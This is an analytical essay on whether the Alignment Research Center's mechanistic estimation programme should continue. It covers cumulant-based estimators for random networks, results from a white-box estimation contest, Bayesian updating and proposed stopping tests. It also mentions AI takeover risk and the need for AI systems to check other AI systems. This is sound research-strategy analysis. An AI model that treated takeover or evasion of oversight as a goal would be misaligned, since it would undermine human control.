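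2. Each neuron then applies a curved or bent function to its sum. The algorithm replaces this function with a series of polynomials suited to a bell curve, called a Hermite expansion, and keeps only some of the terms. This step is an approximation.

The approximation works because different neurons in a wide network are only weakly related. In a network with n neurons per layer, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n. The neglected terms contain higher powers of this covariance, so they shrink quickly as the network gets wider. A neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink, so dropping the same terms there would leave an error that persists at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore add a correction for these cases. When they removed it and a related correction, the error stopped falling with width.

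With the corrections, the algorithm's mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. Tracking covariances (K = 2) takes about as much compute as running the network n times. If we ignore constant factors and measure error relative to the variance of a single output, 256 sampled runs of a network 256 neurons wide give an error of 1/256, while the algorithm gives an error of around 1/65,000 with similar compute.

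Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of width n and any fixed depth, their best algorithm reaches a sufficiently small error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers only neurons that apply polynomials, so they tested the more common kind of neuron experimentally, using about 17 billion samples per network to estimate the right answers. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, even the best versions began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

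The algorithm also estimated the probabilities of rare events well. In one test, it estimated how often an output would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,700 sampled runs. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that. ARC's methods had done worse than competing methods on a similar task in language models, so this is real progress, although random networks are a much easier setting.

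The comparison with sampling counts arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on operations that contribute little to that count. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this. A more serious limit is that the guarantees apply only to networks whose weights are still random. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the network stopped being random as it learned. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the whole result as "an early step".

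### The estimation challenge

ARC plans to start with random networks and work out how to adapt its methods after each step of training. In May 2026, it acknowledged that even its work on random networks was incomplete, because its methods break down as networks get deeper. It hoped the White-Box Estimation Challenge would produce improvements. Contestants could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

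Entrants receive the weights of random networks and must estimate their average outputs within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd scores entrants on their error, which is reduced if they use less than the full budget. The warm-up networks were 256 neurons wide and eight layers deep. The first main phase opened on 18 June with networks of the same width and 32 layers (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). By a simple count, the budget would allow about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network.

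Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Entrants' own reports show the same pattern:

- One team started with an analytic estimator that tracked covariances and lost to plain sampling. It switched to a refined sampler that scored 23 times better, as it explains in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*.
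- skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran each network on a fixed set of very evenly spread inputs and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.
- The entry in *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* used no sampling when making its estimates, having learned from a large collection of networks with known answers. Its mean squared error was about 60 times skye_nygaard's.

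For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, which AIcrowd says was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm's relative error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the network's width and K is the order of the cumulants. In Phase 1, L/n was 32/256, or 1/8, so third-order cumulants would give an error of about 1/500 if the unknown constant were 1. In Phase 2, L/n is 16/1,024, or 1/64, and the same formula gives about 1/260,000. The sampling budget is still about 65,000 runs, which gives an error of about 1/65,000 in both phases. The change could therefore move the contest from a setting that clearly favours sampling to one where ARC's approach might win.

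Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026. When it opened, AIcrowd was still checking the Phase 1 entries on fresh networks, so the entrants' scores are provisional. The ranking may also not reflect everything ARC learns, since ARC could learn how to handle network depth from an entry that scores worse than a sampler. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer separate prizes for methods that improve its understanding, and ARC says it is most interested in mechanistic ones.

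The Phase 1 results don't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good mechanistic estimator exists. Entrants had about six weeks to find one, while statisticians have been improving sampling for decades. But the principle is supposed to cover every architecture, including deep and narrow ones, so Phase 1 was a fair test of how hard such estimators are to find. The results suggest that they are harder to find than ARC expected.

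ARC is in an even weaker position with trained networks. ARC points out that a crude mechanistic estimate is always available. If a model has to choose between ten numbers, one can guess that it is right 10% of the time without analysing it. The difficulty is in improving this guess until it reflects the accuracy the model has learned, using no more computation than sampling would need. ARC can't yet do this to its own standard, even for the tiny AlgZoo models.

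### Updating on years without success

A simple formula shows how far years without success should lower an estimate. Suppose there is a probability p that a problem is solvable by a given approach. If it is solvable, researchers solve it at a constant rate r, so the chance that it is still unsolved after t years is exp(−rt). If it isn't solvable, it is certain to be unsolved. The chance that it is solvable after t years without success is therefore

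p·exp(−rt) / (1 − p + p·exp(−rt))

This example assumes p = 15%, the middle of the 10–20% that Matolcsi reported from his colleagues, and t = 4, roughly the number of years since the 2022 paper. The chance that the problem is solvable falls to 7.3% if solvable problems take five years on average, and to 11.9% if they take fifteen. But the chance of success in the next three years is higher with the five-year average, at 3.3% compared with 2.2%.

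Someone who expected a solution to ARC's problem in about five years thought there was a 55% chance of seeing one by now if the problem was solvable, so the lack of one is fairly strong evidence that it isn't. Someone who expected fifteen years gave that only a 23% chance and has less reason to change their mind, but they must also expect slow progress from now on. "These things take time" is therefore a good reply to the claim that ARC's problem is insoluble, but if it is true, ARC is less likely to succeed before powerful AI makes its work obsolete.

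Both calculations assume that the typical solving time is known. Someone who doesn't know it could spread their belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a solvable problem is as likely to need between one and ten years of work as between ten and a hundred. On this view, before any work is done, success is as likely to come while the total work doubles from four years to eight as while it doubles from one year to two. A team working at a constant pace takes longer over each doubling, so its prospects depend heavily on whether it can speed up.

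The table compares all three beliefs, with p = 15% and four years of failure. The last column supposes that AI lets ARC do thirty years' worth of work in the next three. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

| If the problem is solvable, it takes | Chance that it is solvable | Success in the next 3 years | Success in the next 3 years at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years on average | 7.3% | 3.3% | 7.3% |
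| 15 years on average | 11.9% | 2.2% | 10.3% |
| 1 to 100 years, spread evenly over orders of magnitude | 11.0% | 1.9% | 7.3% |

At the current pace, the person who expected a quick solution is the most optimistic about the next three years. If research became ten times faster, the person who expected the problem to take fifteen years would be the most optimistic, because they have lost less confidence that it is solvable and would now have enough time to solve it. ARC's past slowness therefore matters much less if AI can speed up all of its research, including the conceptual work.

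The formula also treats success as a single event. If success instead requires three discoveries in a row, each taking five years on average, all three are unlikely to come within four years. Four years without a solution would then lower the chance that the problem is solvable only from 15% to 14.4%. Because this is so little evidence, one has to look at progress along the way.

### How much a milestone counts

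Reaching a milestone is evidence that a programme will succeed to the extent that the milestone is more likely if the programme will succeed than if it will fail. The updated odds of success are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities.

Suppose that before either of the following results, ARC had a 10% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 9. The other values are also illustrative:

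| Milestone | Likelihood if ARC will succeed | Likelihood if ARC will fail | Chance of success if ARC reaches it | Chance of success if ARC misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating sampling on wide random networks | 90% | 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| Explaining several small trained networks by a set date | 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |

Beating sampling on random networks deserves a ratio close to 1 because it could easily have happened even if ARC's larger plan is hopeless. The weights in a random network are independent by design, so heuristic assumptions of independence should work unusually well. Wu and colleagues also trace the calculation of averages and covariances through networks back to at least 1999, in work unrelated to ARC's plan. Wu and colleagues extended this method to cumulants of any order and showed that its estimates can then be made as accurate as one likes in wide enough networks.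 That is a substantial mathematical contribution, but it doesn't show that anyone can find the structure that training creates.

Failure on random networks would have been far more informative, because ARC plans to start with random networks and build up to trained ones, so it would have been stuck at the first step. The May 2026 result ruled out such a failure for wide networks but not yet for deep ones.

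Further results of the same kind add less evidence each time. ARC has since developed fairly general methods for a family of problems involving random products. If another team produced an estimator for a different random architecture, that would help ARC's theory, but the earlier successes would already lead us to expect it. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for every such result would soon make ARC look almost certain to succeed, even if it had not explained a single trained network.

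The ratio should be much higher for trained networks because they contain the structure that ARC's plan depends on finding. If ARC explained networks trained on only one task rather than several, Matolcsi would want to see the details before changing his mind much, since the explanation might depend on tricks specific to that task.

The organisers have changed the networks for Phase 2 to suit cumulant methods, so a win for those methods would be weaker evidence that ARC's approach will succeed than a win in Phase 1 would have been. Another win for variations of sampling would be stronger evidence against the approach than their win in Phase 1 was.

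The wide-network estimator also isn't a reason for an outsider to raise Christiano's 10%. He co-wrote the paper on it and published the 10% figure three months later, so the figure already reflects that result.

### Learning or retreat

ARC has changed its target several times. It began with eliciting knowledge from powerful models, then tried to formalise heuristic arguments, then estimated the probability of rare outputs from small language models, and now works mainly on random networks and tiny trained ones. A sceptic could see this as a retreat, because the networks have become simpler, some are untrained, and ARC has put aside both anomaly detection and the formal language without solving either problem.

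Winer's account for the Alignment Research Center supports a more favourable reading. He describes a cycle in which the matching sampling principle led to concrete technical problems, solving some of them clarified the larger plan, and the clearer plan led to new problems. He adds that most of this happened after Matolcsi described the agenda.

ARC's claims have become stronger as its test cases have become easier, most clearly in its decision to leave no fact of pure logic unexplained, which suggests that it is not only retreating. Its work is also more continuous than the list of targets suggests, since the 2026 estimator uses the cumulant propagation that Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC hoped to give interpretability a precise goal and a way to measure progress, even if finding explanations proved too hard in general.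 It can now measure progress by the error of an estimate for a given amount of computation.

The matching sampling principle is a bold claim, but that doesn't make it easy to refute. Somebody would have to show that for some architecture no mechanistic estimator can keep up with sampling. Failing to find such an estimator doesn't prove that none exists, as Phase 1 illustrates. It is easier to test whether ARC can explain particular networks, and ARC has had little success with that so far. Winer says that continued failure to understand even simple structured cases would be "a huge red flag".

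In 2025, Matolcsi compared ARC's programme to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with a Liverpool team studying tiny networks and a New York team discussing how to use explanations that nobody had. The wide-network estimator is solid work at the Liverpool end, and Christiano's 2026 replies made the design at the New York end clearer. The gap between the two ends is accounting for the structure of trained networks, and ARC could produce estimators for random networks for years without narrowing it.

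The evidence so far fits the view that ARC is learning about the problem better than the view that it is retreating from it, mainly because ARC now asks more precise questions and has answered one of them. ARC may still be choosing questions because it can answer them. Explaining several AlgZoo models would largely remove that doubt.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano forecasts that if ARC's current bet is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. This forecast is more useful than the 2022 one because the bet is more specific. The 2022 forecast is still a weak reason to expect the answer to take longer.

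The value of t in the updating formula also depends on whether a change of target restarts the count. Assuming a five-year average, the chance that ARC's problem is solvable is about 12% counting from the matching sampling principle, which is little more than a year old, and 7.3% counting from the 2022 paper. A programme that restarted the count with every new method would never look unpromising, however long it went on. The 2022 date is therefore the better default, and a new method should count as a fresh start only to the extent that it avoids whatever defeated the previous one. ARC has made a fairly good case that its account of what needs explaining does this, but has not yet made one for its approach to finding explanations of trained networks.

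## When the programme should be abandoned

If the time limit is counted from 2022, ARC can't restart it with each new method, but somebody still has to decide when to stop. Neither ARC nor its funders seem to have published a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which they would end or change the programme. Even people who are optimistic about ARC have a reason to want one, because a project with a low chance of success is worth more if somebody can end it early.

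### What the option to stop is worth

Suppose a project costs 8 and has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 100. (All figures in this subsection are illustrative.) The expected prize is 10, so the project has an expected net value of 2.

Now suppose the funder can pay 2 for a first stage and 6 for the rest, and the first stage exposes 60% of the doomed cases. Out of 100 projects, 90 are doomed and the first stage exposes 54 of them. The funder pays the remaining 6 for only 46 projects, so the average cost is 2 + 46% × 6 = 4.76, and the net value rises to 5.24. The projects are no more likely to succeed than before, so the whole gain comes from not paying for the second stage of the 54 exposed projects.

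A realistic test would also end some projects that would have succeeded. If it ended 20% of the would-be successes, the expected prize would fall to 8 and the average cost to 4.64, leaving a net value of 3.36. The funder would still do better with the test than without it, unless the test ended more than about 34% of the would-be successes.

The option to stop is worth more the earlier the test comes. If the funder had to spend 6 of the 8 before learning anything, the net value would be 3.08 instead of 5.24, even if no project were wrongly ended. The option can also justify starting a project that would otherwise not be worth funding. With a 5% chance of success, the project loses 3 on average if the funder must pay for all of it, but gains 0.42 if the funder can stop after the first stage. A sceptic could therefore reasonably pay for the first stage of a plan while refusing to pay for the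 whole. But the option adds nothing if the funder always finds a reason to continue.

Much of the money and research time that ARC would use may still be unspent. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expected the organisation to grow rapidly within a few months. A test that produces a result before new researchers turn down other work would save more than the same test a year later.

### The conditions people have stated

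Christiano has come closest to stating a rule. In a comment under his post, he wrote that ARC is prepared to give up on a method that doesn't scale as well as training does. Suppose that explaining a network of 1,000 parameters takes as much compute as training it, and that this ratio triples whenever the network becomes ten times larger. After nine such steps, at a trillion parameters, explaining the network would take nearly 20,000 times as much compute as training it. If the ratio grew by only 10% at each step, the explanation would take about 2.4 times as much compute as training, which a developer might accept. A workable rule therefore needs to specify how much growth in the ratio is acceptable, but researchers could measure that growth on fairly small networks.

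The condition has two gaps. It applies only to a single method, so ARC could abandon one method after another without ever abandoning the programme. ARC also can't apply it to trained networks until it has a method that explains several networks of different sizes.

Christiano forecast that ARC could learn of a failure between February and August 2027, but this is not a commitment, and he didn't say what ARC would do if there was still no clear answer by August. February matters because he made ARC's agenda his main focus for only six months, so around then he will have to decide how to divide his time, whether or not the answer is clear.

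Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reserves the phrase "huge red flag" for continued failure to find good toy examples of structure. ARC's best guess is that an estimator should receive structure in a compressed form. The usual measure of compressibility is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. This doesn't quite measure structure, because a random string can't be compressed even though "it's random" covers everything important about it. ARC therefore also draws on sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the object is a typical member.

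Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describes the network completely, but running it would mean repeating all of the training. Winer suggests that the right advice for an estimator might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

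A toy example would be a far simpler computation on which an ordinary estimator fails and this sort of advice corrects it. ARC's researchers would probably recognise one if they found it. But Winer sets no deadline and no limit on failed attempts, so no particular date or result would oblige anyone to act on the warning.

Hilton wrote in 2025 that ARC's top priority should be to come up with and test concrete cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds. That was a promise to look for stopping conditions, and it was sensible while the plan was still vague.

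Matolcsi would be extremely impressed by one method that explained several networks trained on different tasks. Outsiders could recognise this milestone more easily than any of the others, but he is a sceptic describing what would make him more hopeful. He expects ARC to miss it, so he would learn little from a miss. The milestone could serve as a stopping rule if somebody set a deadline, defined "explain" and specified what would happen after a miss.

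One reader suggested chess programs as a stage between tiny networks and language models. Christiano replied that ARC expects a chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model, although chess has known rules, which avoids some of the difficulty of real-world inputs. A failure on chess would therefore come too late to save much work, and small trained networks are a better early test.

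As things stand, none of these conditions would oblige ARC to abandon the programme. Christiano's scaling condition and Matolcsi's milestone are the most useful starting points, because an outsider could check whether either had been met.

### Statements since August 2026

In mid-November, the newest entry on ARC's blog was Winer's account from June. This is only weak evidence that ARC had no new results, since the blog didn't list Christiano's August post.

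According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano told journalists in October that ARC's chance of success was closer to 10% than 50%. He added that its research could become useful at some point but would probably not fundamentally change people's ability to control AI. Both remarks fit his August estimate, so they don't suggest that he had learned much about ARC's bet in those two months.

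Christiano's view of the time available matters more for a stopping rule. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave perhaps a one in three chance that superintelligence would exist within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. In lectures published the same month, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he called the risk high over the next three years, with much of it coming after the first year.

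If we assume for illustration that the one-in-three chance is spread so that each month carries the same risk, superintelligence has about an 11% chance of arriving before the end of February 2027, 27% before the end of August and 41% before the end of February 2028. A funder who gives ARC another year to prove itself therefore takes a considerable risk that the answer will come too late to use.

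Short timelines also make a missed milestone stronger evidence that ARC won't succeed in time. ARC could fail to explain small networks in 2027 and still succeed if it had twenty years, but with only three it would almost certainly have to explain them early. It would still need time to explain large networks, handle real-world data and persuade developers to use the result.

### Other groups that changed course

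The closest precedent is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on alignment theory. MIRI started new research directions in 2017 and announced the following year that it would keep most of the results private by default. In December 2020 it reported that progress had been slower than its leaders had hoped and that they were turning much of their attention to looking for more promising approaches. It didn't find a replacement research plan it trusted, and in January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

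MIRI's leaders stopped their research programme after about three years because they were disappointed with it, without a test that outsiders could see. They deserve credit for their honesty, since nobody else could have shown that the work was failing. But outsiders couldn't learn whether the ideas were wrong or just needed more time, and other theorists couldn't build on whatever was worth keeping. ARC publishes much more, so if it stops, other researchers could learn from its failure.

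MIRI's experience also shows that ending a programme doesn't by itself produce a better one. MIRI took about three years to move from doubting its research to adopting a new strategy. A group that expects dangerous AI within three years would want to choose an alternative before it needed one.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course differently. It had worked on sparse autoencoders since at least early 2024 but gave them lower priority in March 2025. By December it had moved to pragmatic work, choosing problems partly by comparative advantage.

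The decision was easier than ARC's would be, because another method, the linear probe, did the same job better, and the team's researchers could apply their skills to other problems in the same models. But nobody has a proven method for ARC's most ambitious goal, finding a trigger that testers can't produce, so a funder who waits for a better method to displace ARC's could wait indefinitely.

Some funders plan from the beginning for a decision on whether to continue. For the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI, its programme on mathematical safety guarantees, the British agency ARIA planned small awards for developing proposals before a much larger grant. Under such a scheme, a project that has not made its case gets no more money by default, whereas an open-ended grant continues until someone decides to stop it.

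### Stopping too late and stopping too early

People often continue with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it, which economists call the sunk cost fallacy. In the example above, suppose the funder has spent 6 of the 8 and the chance of success has fallen to 1%. The expected prize is now 1 and the remaining cost is 2, so the funder should stop. If the chance were 3%, the expected prize would be 3 and the funder should continue, even though a 3% chance would not have justified paying the full 8 at the start.

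Past work therefore counts in the programme's favour only if it has made the remaining work easier. ARC's work since 2022 gives it a head start only if its methods for random networks also work on trained ones. Otherwise, a new team with a better idea would have nearly as much work left as ARC, and ARC's years of effort would be no reason to prefer it.

Changing the target is a less obvious way of stopping too late. A team that misses one goal can nearly always find a similar goal that it has met. A good rule should still allow changes that make the plan harder to satisfy, such as Christiano's decision that ARC should explain every fact of pure logic. It should reject a new target that ARC could meet while failing the old one, unless ARC made the change before it knew the result.

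Stopping too early can be just as harmful. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, after seven years of largely secret work, and reviewers then found a serious gap. More than a year later, he was close to giving up when he saw how to repair it. A one-year deadline would have ended the attempt weeks or months before it succeeded. His case shows that late success is possible, but not how common it is, because few people hear about mathematicians who spent as long on a gap they never closed.

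Stopping early would be especially hard to reverse at ARC, because very few people know its methods and they would soon take other jobs. If the idea looked promising again a year later, someone would have to rebuild the team. A funder should therefore require somewhat stronger evidence to close ARC than to close an evaluation project that others could easily restart.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

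The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell a healthy change of plan from an excuse. In his account, published around 1970, a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members won't give up, surrounded by assumptions that they adjust when results go against the programme. The programme is progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some come true, and degenerating if they only explain away known results.

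The hard core of ARC's programme is that computational phenomena have explanations and that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. ARC has dropped two of its adjustable assumptions, the idea that an explanation may treat some logical facts as brute facts and the plan to ration effort among the things that need explaining.

By this standard, ARC's programme has so far been progressive on random networks but is untested on trained ones, which are harder and matter more. ARC predicted that it could beat sampling on random networks, and it did for wide ones, although variations of sampling led the first main phase of its contest. Its new ideas have yet to produce a successful prediction on trained networks.

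Lakatos's distinction is a poor stopping rule because it has no time limit. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that every atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight, about 35.5, seemed to refute this, and decades of more careful measurement didn't remove the discrepancy. In the twentieth century, chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37. Prout's idea had been largely right, although for most of a century it would have looked like a degenerating programme.

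Lakatos accepted this and thought that people could rationally stick with a degenerating programme if they were honest about the risk. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit can't rule anything out. The objection is stronger for alignment than for chemistry, because chemists could wait a century. Lakatos's idea is still useful for record-keeping. If ARC recorded the predictions that followed from each change of plan, outsiders could later count how many came true.

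### Ending, narrowing or pausing

ARC doesn't have to close if it misses a test. Ending the programme means giving up the hard core and releasing the researchers to work on something else. This makes sense if the evidence counts against finding explanations at all, not just one way of finding them, or if the researchers have much better uses for their time. The second condition is plausible on Christiano's timelines, since he thinks developers should probably slow down now and several of ARC's researchers could help with the urgent work.

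Narrowing the programme means dropping its ambitious goals and keeping the parts that are useful by themselves, such as estimators or a technique for finding rare outputs. A funder should pay for these by-products only if they beat existing interpretability and evaluation methods at a task somebody needs done. Narrowing is the easiest option to abuse, because almost any team can point to some by-product. Without a comparison against existing methods, a failed programme could continue under a different name.

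Pausing means keeping the ambitious goals but waiting until AI systems can do the work. The case for pausing has strengthened since the summer. According to *AI #189*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI released AI solutions in October to 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of heavy computation on each. In November, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, and that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

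If that proof holds up, AI will have established an assumption that ARC had to make in one of its own examples. Winer's estimator for numbers with an even number of prime factors assumes that one number's value gives no information about another's, and he notes that this unproved assumption would follow from the Riemann Hypothesis. But mathematicians had already stated these problems precisely, whereas ARC still has to work out what counts as a good explanation of a trained network.

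A pause would also depend on somebody noticing when to end it. If AI advances as fast as Christiano fears, there might be only weeks or months between a system that can do ARC's conceptual work and one that people can't control. He predicts in BetaKit's report that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will need AI systems to check other AI systems. A team that returned at that point would have little time to judge machine-written explanations and couldn't fully trust its advisers.

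A sensible pause would keep one or two people on the programme. They could write down ARC's open problems for readers who have never worked there, and give the same conceptual problems to each new frontier model. If a model produced a convincing toy example of structure, that would be a reason to restart the full programme. This would cost much less than the full programme and preserve some of the knowledge that closing it completely would lose.

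### A proposed set of dated tests

The author proposes the tests below, which neither ARC nor any funder has adopted. The tests turn the conditions above into rules with dates and consequences.

| Date | What ARC must show | If ARC misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2027 | A worked toy example of structure: a simple computation on which a standard estimator fails, and short advice that repairs it and would also repair related cases | ARC hires no more researchers for the ambitious programme until it has one |
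| 31 August 2027 | One method that explains trained networks on at least three AlgZoo tasks, including networks trained after ARC fixed the method | ARC ends the full programme and chooses between closing, narrowing and pausing |
| 29 February 2028 | The cost of finding an explanation, compared with the cost of training, grows by no more than 25% for each tenfold increase in size, over at least a hundredfold range | ARC gives up the method, and the programme too unless another method has already passed the August test |

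For the August test, "explain" should mean that the method estimates each network's accuracy at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The test needs new networks because ARC could otherwise pass by studying a few familiar ones for months and building a separate trick for each. To pass, the method should have to succeed on most of the new networks.

The tolerance in the last test would allow explaining a trillion-parameter network to cost about seven times as much as training it, if the two cost the same at a thousand parameters. That is a lot for a commercial developer to spend, but a government that feared a takeover might well pay it. A stricter limit could rule out a usable method because of measurement noise.

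Two outsiders with no financial tie to ARC should judge the results, ideally one complexity theorist and one interpretability researcher. To decide whether a method is mechanistic, they could use the list of prohibitions in Winer's account for the Alignment Research Center. It extends the ban on trusting samples to any complicated object built from the network, which would rule out an estimator that hides sampling inside such an object. A method may still use random numbers to choose which parts of a network to examine closely.

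The February test alone would not justify closing ARC. ARC might find a way to explain trained networks before it fully understood any toy example, and the red flag is only one researcher's judgement. But the test comes before the most expensive growth, when slowing down would save the most money with the least loss.

The August test should be strong enough to end the programme. Suppose that ARC has a 10% chance of success beforehand, that a programme which is going to succeed has an 80% chance of passing by that date, and that one which is going to fail has a 5% chance. Missing the test would then lower ARC's chance to about 2.3%. In the earlier comparison with an invented rival project, ARC needed a total chance of about 2.5% to match it, assuming that half of its successes would not have happened otherwise. A miss would put ARC just below that line. (These figures are illustrative too.)

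If only half of the programmes that were going to succeed could pass by August 2027, a miss would leave ARC with a 5.5% chance of success, and it should continue. Whether a miss justifies abandoning the programme therefore depends on whether the deadline is fair. August 2027 is reasonably fair if ARC has only a few years, because a programme that can't explain networks with about a thousand parameters by then is unlikely to reach frontier models in time. Someone who expects powerful AI to take another fifteen years should choose a later date.

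ARC should be able to postpone the August and February 2028 dates once, by six months, and only if governments or the leading developers have agreed to a slowdown. Work that AI systems do for ARC should count towards a pass. If another group or an AI company passes first, ARC should not treat that as its own success. The programme's hard core would look much more plausible, but the programme could add less to what others would achieve without it, and ARC's researchers might do more good by checking the other group's explanations than by finding their own.
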